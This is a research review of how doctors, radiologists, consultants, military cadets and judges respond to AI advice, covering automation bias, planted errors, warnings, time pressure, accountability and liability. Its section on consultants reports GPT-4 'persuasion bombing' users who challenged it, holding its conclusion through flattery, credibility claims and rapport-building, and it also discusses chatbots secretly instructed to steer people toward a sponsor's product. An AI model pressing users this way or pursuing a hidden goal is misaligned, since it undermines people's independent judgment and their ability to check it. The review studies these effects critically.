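Most experiments on professionals test how they respond when an AI system is wrong, rather than when it is trying to persuade them. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot about a patient with chest pain, and it suggests a strained muscle when the patient has a blood clot in the lung. If nobody intended the error and the chatbot doesn't press the point, the doctor has received mistaken advice. If she objects that the patient's oxygen level is low and the chatbot gives more arguments for a strained muscle, it is defending its advice. If a drug company has secretly instructed the chatbot to favor its painkiller, the company is deliberately using it to persuade her while hiding the goal.

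A doctor who is good at catching mistakes may still be swayed in an argument, or fail to notice that someone has chosen which arguments she hears, so results for one situation may not hold for the others. Nearly all the evidence on professionals concerns mistaken advice and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available information shows it to be wrong.

### Doctors given wrong recommendations

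*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, had access to the original recommendations. The other half had access to a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

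Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in then graded the participants' reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9 percent with the original recommendations and 73.3 percent with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1 percent with the flawed set.

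These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the errors was probably larger.

The researchers planted the errors, but ChatGPT didn't argue for them, so the study tested mistaken advice. It compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that the flawed recommendations left physicians worse off than they would have been alone. Other research suggests this can happen. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy below its level without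 AI.

Whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI or a human may matter little to physicians when the wording is identical. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. By contrast, the online participants in Jones and colleagues' study followed GPT-5 much more often than human advisers, but those advisers wrote their own arguments, so the wording differed as well as the source.

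### How much experience helps

The best-known evidence on how experience affects responses to AI advice predates most medical use of chatbots. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

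| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 pp |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 pp |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 pp |

Experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with one. When the suggestions were right, the three groups' accuracy differed by less than 3 percentage points, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would hardly notice how much experience matters.

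This study also tested responses to mistaken advice. As Sánchez points out, the AI was simulated, it made errors far more often than systems used in hospitals do, and no patient's care depended on the readings. The figures show that specialists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

A more reliable tool would produce fewer errors, but radiologists might be more likely to follow the ones that remained. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

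An AI system can also mislead professionals by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the median share they detected fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. Because the same readers also worked unaided, this study does show AI making specialists worse than they were alone, though it was small and included an unusually high proportion of AI errors.

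Specialists may also have less to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists. When the model's answers were biased, much of the benefit disappeared. Expertise in the subject therefore seems to make doctors depend less on AI, which limits both the help and the harm.

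This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that the AI advantage was smaller among online participants who knew more about an issue. But neither study tested whether specialists can resist arguments aimed at them.

All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken a 20-hour course in AI, so the trial shows that this training didn't fully protect them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell how much the training reduced the harm, if at all.

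### Warning signals and explanations

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up with a trial of warnings, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the recommendations available to both groups contained serious errors in three cases. One group also learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and saw an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each case. The rating was the average judgment of three language models from different families.

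The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The earlier trial found a 14-point loss, but the two trials differed in model, physicians and comparison, so they don't show how much of that loss warnings would undo. The trial of warnings also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

The traffic light shows a busy doctor where to be careful, which is more useful than a general warning to be more careful everywhere, as long as the light is right. But if the three rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could make a wrong diagnosis look safer. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, and errors that models make on their own could be harder for other models to detect.

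Explanations might also help doctors find errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group worked alone, while the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

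| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Agreement with GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 pp (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 pp (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 pp | 30% |

(The ranges separate cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct from cases in which it wasn't. For the list, agreement means agreeing with the first diagnosis.)

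A list of possible diagnoses seems the most dangerous format, although doctors routinely make such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Perhaps a list from GPT-4 gives the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives. Radiologists made the best decisions when they saw step-by-step reasoning, but they were no less likely to agree with a wrong diagnosis than when they saw only an answer.

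The differences between formats are less certain than they look, because GPT-4 didn't always get the same cases wrong in each format. With accuracy of 75, 65 and 80 percent on 20 cases, it was wrong in five, seven and four. Some of these cases may have been harder, and a radiologist could reach the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 without being influenced by it. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They note that this also removed cases in which GPT-4's help could have made the most difference.

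### When doctors adapt the advice or ignore it

An experiment from late 2025 shows why it isn't enough to count how often doctors accept a recommendation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examined treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers' AI system estimates the risk of death under 12 combinations of the two and recommends the combination with the lowest risk.

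The system's choices were associated with better results overall than the original doctors' choices in the records of 6,928 earlier patients, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The researchers therefore built their experiment from complex cases. A panel of five sepsis experts first rated every possible treatment. The 228 American critical care physicians then each made as many as six decisions, one of them without AI.

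| What the AI showed | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Unaided physicians made the optimal choice 47.1 percent of the time. This rate did not differ significantly with any of the three formats of AI advice. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it.

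An AI recommendation raised the share of physicians choosing the AI's exact plan from 8.0 to 26.8 percent, and poor advice raised it about as much as good advice. But many physicians who received poor advice chose a plan close to the AI's, such as one with the same drug but a different amount of fluid. These plans were optimal much more often than plans further from the AI's recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the recommendation prompted physicians to reassess the patient and then correct the AI's plan.

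The advice in this experiment was sometimes wrong, but nobody had added the errors deliberately, and the system didn't defend its recommendation. Physicians may find it harder to improve a poor plan if a chatbot objects to each correction.

Doctors can also make too little use of AI. Sánchez reports a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, not a significant difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial tested access to a model that was usually right and didn't establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

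One large trial in real clinics found no measurable effect on doctors' decisions. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to see a specialist either directly or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report before they met the patient.

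The researchers then tested whether an algorithm could identify from specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot. It did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences in the recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. Consultations were 29 percent shorter when patients had used the chatbot, so the specialists weren't ignoring the reports.

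The AI's reports agreed with the specialists' notes in about two-thirds of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6 percent; in the remainder, the specialists had left that part of their notes blank. A doctor who copies a correct diagnosis writes much the same thing as one who reaches it independently, so Tao and colleagues go too far in calling these figures compelling evidence that the specialists didn't just adopt what the AI had written. The trial shows that a mostly accurate chatbot didn't noticeably change decisions in ordinary practice, but it can't show what the specialists would have done with a wrong report, because the researchers didn't plant any errors.

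### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

The main study of advice that an AI defends comes from Boston Consulting Group (BCG). *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes how researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick recorded consultants' conversations with GPT-4. The consultants used GPT-4, which had no hidden goal, to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment.

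When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 first added supporting statistics and other details. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. When they pressed further, it combined claims about its credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. The researchers called this pattern "persuasion bombing".

Published accounts give different numbers of participants. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) mentions 244 consultants, while Walsh mentions 72 who tried to validate GPT-4's output. The 244 appear to be everyone in the study, and the 72 only those who challenged GPT-4 in the chat. If so, about 70 percent never challenged it there, although they may have checked its work elsewhere, and the findings about escalation apply only to the other 30 percent.

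The transcripts show how GPT-4 argued, but not whether its arguments changed anyone's decision. To find out, the researchers would have needed a similar group of consultants whose chatbot answered objections neutrally or admitted its errors. Without one, nobody can tell whether a consultant who kept GPT-4's recommendation did so because the chatbot defended it or would have kept it anyway. A consultant who stopped objecting may have been convinced, run out of patience or decided to ignore the chatbot.

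The link between harder challenges and stronger defenses is also difficult to interpret, because the consultants decided when to object and how forcefully. Someone who asks for a justification three times will receive more justification than someone who asks once. Downes, a critic of the study, argues that GPT-4 was imitating how people respond when asked to validate an answer. He also doubts that the task had a single correct answer. If it didn't, defending a recommendation wasn't necessarily a failure to correct an error.

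Downes's other objection is that the model dates from 2023. Other chatbots have behaved quite differently. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied, GPT-4o conceded more than the people it argued with. How firmly a chatbot defends its position probably depends on the model, its instructions and whether it takes a side from the start.

The transcripts show a weakness in one common safeguard, asking a chatbot whether its own answer is right. They don't support the broader conclusion of Hila Lifshitz, who co-wrote the BCG study and told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." A consultant who looks up the sales figures in another source gets evidence that GPT-4 hasn't selected.

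### Cadets and members of the public

Only a few experiments compare future or current professionals with the public on the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group had attended university and was 25 or younger, to match the cadets.

Participants saw an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, with a note that the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

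| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, according to the paper's data summary | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer, according to the paper's main text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets switched a little over half as often as the public in both sets of switching rates, though the paper doesn't explain why it gives two. The rates for following wrong advice look low because they also count rounds in which the advice was right. In the easier rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI.

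Cadets also paid more attention than the public to the quality of the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. The public changed their answers about equally often in both situations. Neither group responded very differently to AI and human advisers.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so the cadet had nothing to change. Five of the ten rounds were easier, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have had about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, which is nearly all of them. If rounds in which the AI agreed count as rejections, the 44 percent figure is weak evidence of distrust of AI.

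Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often. But the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds without time pressure, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, who were close to guessing and so had good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of ability. In the same analysis, knowledge of AI and experience with it didn't predict who followed wrong advice.

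The groups also differed in other ways. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread. The cadets were mostly men, all came from one American institution and received a little course credit for taking part. They were also students, with little or no experience of commanding soldiers.

The experiment tested how cadets respond to mistaken advice delivered as a single recommendation. Cadets couldn't ask the AI for its reasons or get a response to their doubts. The results are encouraging about how cadets treat a label on a screen, but they don't show how an officer would fare in an argument with a chatbot.

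### Judges and other officials

Research on judges has mostly examined risk scores and, more recently, access to chatbots. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. They would often have decided the same way without the tool, so this figure doesn't measure how many decisions it changed. In a laboratory study that measured change directly, participants who weren't judges revised their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

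The review also cites several studies in which people often overrode the recommendations. In one, some judges made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently by using information it didn't have, such as details in the case reports. The same information made other judges' decisions harder to predict. Letting judges reject advice can therefore improve or worsen decisions, depending on the judge.

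The largest experiment, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. Two groups received JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on Pakistani law, for their everyday work. One of these groups was also trained to use it, while the other took a general course on technology and law. The third group took only the general course.

Training in JudgeGPT itself increased the tool's use fourfold compared with the general course. It also led judges to use the tool more for improving and summarizing text, and less for open legal questions, where errors are harder to check. Courts resolved an estimated 6.3 percent more cases per year in a district with the median share of judges who had both the tool and this training. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing showed little change in religious or gender bias.

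These results are reassuring about giving judges a helpful tool, but the experiment tested the effect of access, not whether judges resist bad advice. JudgeGPT wasn't designed to persuade judges to make a particular ruling. Appeals are also an imperfect measure of a ruling's quality, since a losing party may lack the money to appeal or may not notice that the judge relied on a mistake. The effect of the training on how judges used the tool may be more relevant to persuasion, because a judge who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph gives it fewer chances to influence the verdict than one who asks how to decide the case.

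More is known about how civil servants use AI than about how it influences them. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that public employees mostly use commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, and that many adopted them on their own rather than through their employer. Frontline staff used generative AI at least as much as their colleagues but knew less about the rules for it. If an employer adds warning signals to its official AI system, they won't protect employees who use a different system.

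There are few comparable experiments on analysts, financial advisers or legislators. Greubel and colleagues' experiment included financial advisers, and Hackenburg and colleagues' study included canvassers and debaters, but only as persuaders.

Political science research gives some reason to expect experts and the public to react similarly. In a 2022 article that Kahn and colleagues cite, Joshua Kertzer compared paired experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens and concluded that researchers tend to overstate the differences between them. But those experiments mostly used short written scenarios. They offer a reasonable starting assumption about how a legislator might react to a message, but are a weaker guide to how a doctor might respond to a chatbot's claim when the patient is in the room and the doctor can check it.

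### Professionals and hidden goals

None of these studies tested whether a chatbot could steer professionals toward a hidden goal in their own field through conversation. The closest evidence comes from consumers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 frequent eBook readers browsed a real catalog and chose a book to receive. When a chatbot actively promoted sponsored titles with no restrictions on how it did so, 61.2 percent chose one. The share was substantially lower when the chatbot only placed sponsored titles first and described them neutrally.

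The research on doctors lacks a comparison between those two conditions. A trial with planted errors is closer to the neutral list, because it shows the doctor a wrong answer to accept or reject. A chatbot with a goal could choose an error that is hard to check, present the evidence selectively and adjust its case when the doctor objects, which could make it more dangerous than a mistaken chatbot. But a specialist might recognize a one-sided case for a drug more readily than an isolated diagnostic error, especially after years of dealing with sales representatives. Deliberate persuasion could therefore cause a larger or smaller loss among the same physicians than the 14 points in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

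## Time pressure and accountability

Professionals often have to decide quickly and justify the decision later, unlike most participants in persuasion experiments. Researchers have studied how time pressure and accountability affect people's use of AI advice, but mostly separately.

### What a deadline can do

A deadline can make people rely more on AI because it leaves less time for checking. A doctor with ten minutes can compare a chatbot's answer with the patient's record, but with thirty seconds she can judge little more than how the answer reads, so confident wording may influence her more. People also tend to estimate by adjusting from the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring, and in a hurry they may stop adjusting too soon.

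But a deadline can also protect people, because an argument takes time to read. In the experiments against human experts, the AI's messages were 294 words long. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, one message takes over a minute to read, and someone with ten seconds would read about 40 words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often, and that much of this increase came when the predictions were wrong. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower to answer, so those explanations might be less persuasive under a strict time limit.

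The effect of time pressure also depends on when it occurs. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants formed an opinion before they saw the AI's suggestion. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision. The effect of having more time before the suggestion depended on the task. People who are rushed before they see the suggestion may form only a weak opinion. The AI has less chance to change people's opinions when the final decision is rushed.

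### Experiments with time limits

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 online participants to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. Half the participants saw a clock with a recommended time of 60 seconds per alien. The accuracy score gave half credit for an acceptable but inferior medicine.

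| Help from the AI | Followed inferior or wrong advice, no clock | Followed it, with clock | Accuracy, no clock | Accuracy, with clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown before the person decided | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| Shown after a first decision | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |
| None | – | – | 66% | 51% |

Time pressure clearly increased reliance on poor advice when people saw the advice before deciding. The increase was smaller and less certain among people who had already decided. Even so, people under time pressure did much better with the AI than without it, because its advice was usually good. Relying on a mostly accurate adviser is a reasonable way to save time, but that doesn't hold for a chatbot instructed to argue for the wrong answer.

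In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without time pressure, which had no significant effect on how often they followed poor advice. People who had worked under time pressure kept working fast after it ended, which would hide some of the difference between the two conditions. Professionals might likewise carry habits from a busy shift into a quiet one.

The best evidence on professionals comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimates on screen. In both rounds, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

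Participants using the AI abandoned a correct judgment for its wrong one equally often with and without time pressure, in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7 percent) in each condition. A judgment counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold used in genetic testing. The 280 assessments include images on which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. The average error in the 19 cases was 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to show that time pressure makes mistakes larger.

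Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far participants' estimates moved toward the AI's:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

A pathologist who first says 20 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent has a reliance of 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. In this example, the shift toward the AI's estimate would grow from 9.6 to 10.8 points.

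Some of this increase may not reflect reliance on the AI. If the same pathologist had moved away from the AI, to 10 percent, the formula would still give 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. Hurried estimates vary more between attempts, and this variation alone could raise the score. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much estimates change on their own.

A similar problem arises when people disagree with an AI more often. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 online participants saw two photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and said whether they showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and answered again.

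They changed their answer on 17.7 percent of trials after a two-second view and 14.8 percent after a ten-second view. But their first answers were less accurate after two seconds (about 63 percent correct, compared with 68 after ten), so they disagreed with the system more often. By a rough calculation from these figures, they switched in about 45 percent of disagreements after two seconds and 42 percent after ten. More than half the increase in switching therefore came from more frequent disagreement, rather than from giving in more readily.

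Hua and colleagues found no significant increase in how often participants accepted wrong verdicts under time pressure. But the system made only two errors per time condition, and accuracy on those trials fell by 44 percent after a two-second view and 31 percent after a ten-second view. A larger experiment might well find a difference. The time limit applied only to viewing the photographs, so participants could think about the system's verdict for as long as they liked.

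Time limits can also make professionals' own answers much worse. In *The PERFORM Study*, resident doctors' accuracy on obstetrics and gynecology cases fell from 73.2 to 49.6 percent when their time was limited. Doctors who are short of time have more to gain from good advice, but they are probably also less able to tell when advice is bad.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) reports the experiment most relevant to persuasion. It asked 302 online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. Participants judged each review, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was wrong on half the reviews. One group also saw an explanation, written by ChatGPT, that defended the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

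With these explanations, participants who had to answer within 30 seconds to earn a bonus were less likely to correct their own mistakes when the AI was right, and less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. They took only about 20 seconds per review, while people without a time limit averaged 30. Seeing a clock seems to have made them hurry more than they needed to.

These results don't support a general rule that time pressure increases reliance. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with opposite results. Yet *Offloading Score* (2026) assumes the rule in testing a new measure of reliance on AI. In that study, 20 people had one hour for a programming task and 20 had four hours, on the assumption that a valid measure would give the one-hour group higher scores. Anyone who accepts the measure on the basis of this test can't also use its scores as independent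 evidence for the rule.

### Having to justify a decision

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to others and bear its consequences. It seems an obvious protection against bad advice, but Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concluded from a large body of research that it can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse. Three conditions are especially important for decisions made with AI:

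- **Whether people know what their audience thinks.** An official whose director is enthusiastic about the new AI system can please the director by following it. If she doesn't know the director's view, she has more reason to prepare for objections from either side.
- **Whether they must justify the process or the outcome.** A fund manager who has to explain how she reached a decision has a reason to examine the evidence. If only the return counts, she may become more anxious without becoming more careful, or stick with a failing investment to prove that it was right.
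- **Whether they know before they decide.** A doctor who expects questions can look for weaknesses in her first impression. If she learns of the review afterward, she is more likely to look for arguments that support what she has already done.

Accountability helps most when people know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose opinion they can't guess. Many workplaces don't meet these conditions. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability didn't always lead them to emphasize the most accurate information, and could lead them to favor information acceptable to the people they answered to.

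In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made people accountable for different parts of their performance on a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. They were less likely to miss problems that the aid failed to report, and less likely to follow it when more reliable instruments contradicted it. Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

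The result was different for professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance in a flight simulator, and this had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps pilots already feel responsible for a flight, so an experimenter's instructions add little. Careful pilots may feel more accountable and also check more, in which case the feeling itself may not have prevented any errors.

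Putting money at stake is a simpler way to make people bear the consequences of a decision. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when money was at stake. They also became more willing to withhold an answer, whether or not they had AI advice.

Haduong and Smith found a less encouraging effect when participants lost 80 cents for each wrong answer as well as earning 50 cents for each right one. The penalty didn't make them better at resisting wrong advice, and those who saw ChatGPT's explanations kept a correct first answer about 8 percent less often than without the penalty. Participants had to pay for mistakes but didn't have to explain them to anyone, so the penalty resembles accountability for outcomes rather than for reasoning.

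### Who gets the blame

A professional who disagrees with an AI may also worry about how the decision will look if something goes wrong. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, had 2,808 people judge an invented malpractice case. A cancer patient was harmed after a doctor gave her either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. The hospital's AI had recommended either the dose she received or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

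| Raters | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper gives the physicians' rating for an unusual dose with AI agreement as 60.07, but its other results show that 6.07 is meant.)

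On average, all three groups found the doctor's decision more reasonable when the AI had agreed with it. Among the US public, the AI's agreement raised the rating by about 0.4 points with either dose, slightly more than following standard practice did. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that it makes little difference whether a doctor accepts or rejects an AI's recommendation of unusual treatment. This is because the doctor has to depart from either standard practice or the AI's advice, and so gives up one defense to get the other.

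The physicians' ratings are particularly relevant because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in such cases. But a difference of less than a point on a rating scale may not change a verdict, and real cases involve testimony and argument.

Judgments about liability can vary much more. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), people considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. AZmed, a radiology AI company, reports that in this study of 1,334 Americans, 72.9 percent held a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, compared with 50.0 percent when the AI had missed it too. The first figure dropped to 48.8 percent when participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false.

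These participants knew that the patient had a brain bleed, but a radiologist at work doesn't yet know which alarms are false, and the figures give her a reason to accept a doubtful one. The figures cover only missed abnormalities, so they don't show how people would judge a radiologist who followed a false alarm and caused an unnecessary operation.

Professionals can't count on an AI being blamed instead of them. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors assigned some fault to the AI system in only about a quarter of their judgments. In a second phase, some of this blame shifted to the victim or to the person using the AI. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), slightly less responsibility shifted to an AI adviser than to a human one, but people who followed AI advice weren't punished more harshly than those who followed human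 advice.

Fear of blame may lessen with experience. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports that some British radiologists were wary at first of disagreeing with a system that prioritized chest X-rays, but soon became comfortable overriding it. But the legal risk could grow. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* notes that courts could eventually treat it as negligent to ignore AI once its use is part of standard care.

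### A doctor who must record a reason

Suppose an emergency doctor receives 100 recommendations from her hospital's AI system, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. At first, she can accept or override each one with a click. Then the hospital starts to require a written reason for every override. With invented numbers, the rule could work in two ways:

| Situation | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | All overrides | Mistakes |
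|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 8 | 10 | 18 | 12 |
| The rule makes her check | 9 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| The rule discourages her | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 |

In the second row, having to write a reason makes her look for evidence. For example, the system recommends sending home a patient with chest pain, and she has doubts. Because she must give a reason for them, she checks the patient's oxygen level, finds it low and orders a scan. In other cases, she finds nothing to support her doubts and accepts advice she would have been wrong to reject.

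In the third row, she gives in when her doubts are hard to put into words. She may have noticed something in how a patient spoke, but "seemed unwell" looks weak beside the system's list of findings. One psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* asked about AI-supported recommendations, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" A doctor with this worry might prefer to leave no record that she disagreed.

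The hospital would see overrides fall from 18 to 12 in both cases, so the number of overrides can't show whether the rule made patients safer. The rule is also one-sided, because accepting a recommendation requires no explanation. A chatbot that argues for its recommendation would add to this imbalance by giving her a ready-made case for accepting, while she has to write the case against accepting herself.

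### Both conditions at once

Accountability can lead a doctor to check an answer more carefully, but checking takes time. Choosing the answer that is easiest to defend takes almost none, so an accountable doctor who is rushed may do that instead. If the chatbot has already supplied a justification, following its advice could be both the fastest choice and the one that best protects her from blame.

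Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a study in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's alert, 75 percent of the jurors found the radiologist at fault, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had looked twice. The second look made the decision easier to defend, but a radiologist with a long queue of scans may not have time for one. AJMC (2026) notes that the study can't predict the outcome of real cases.

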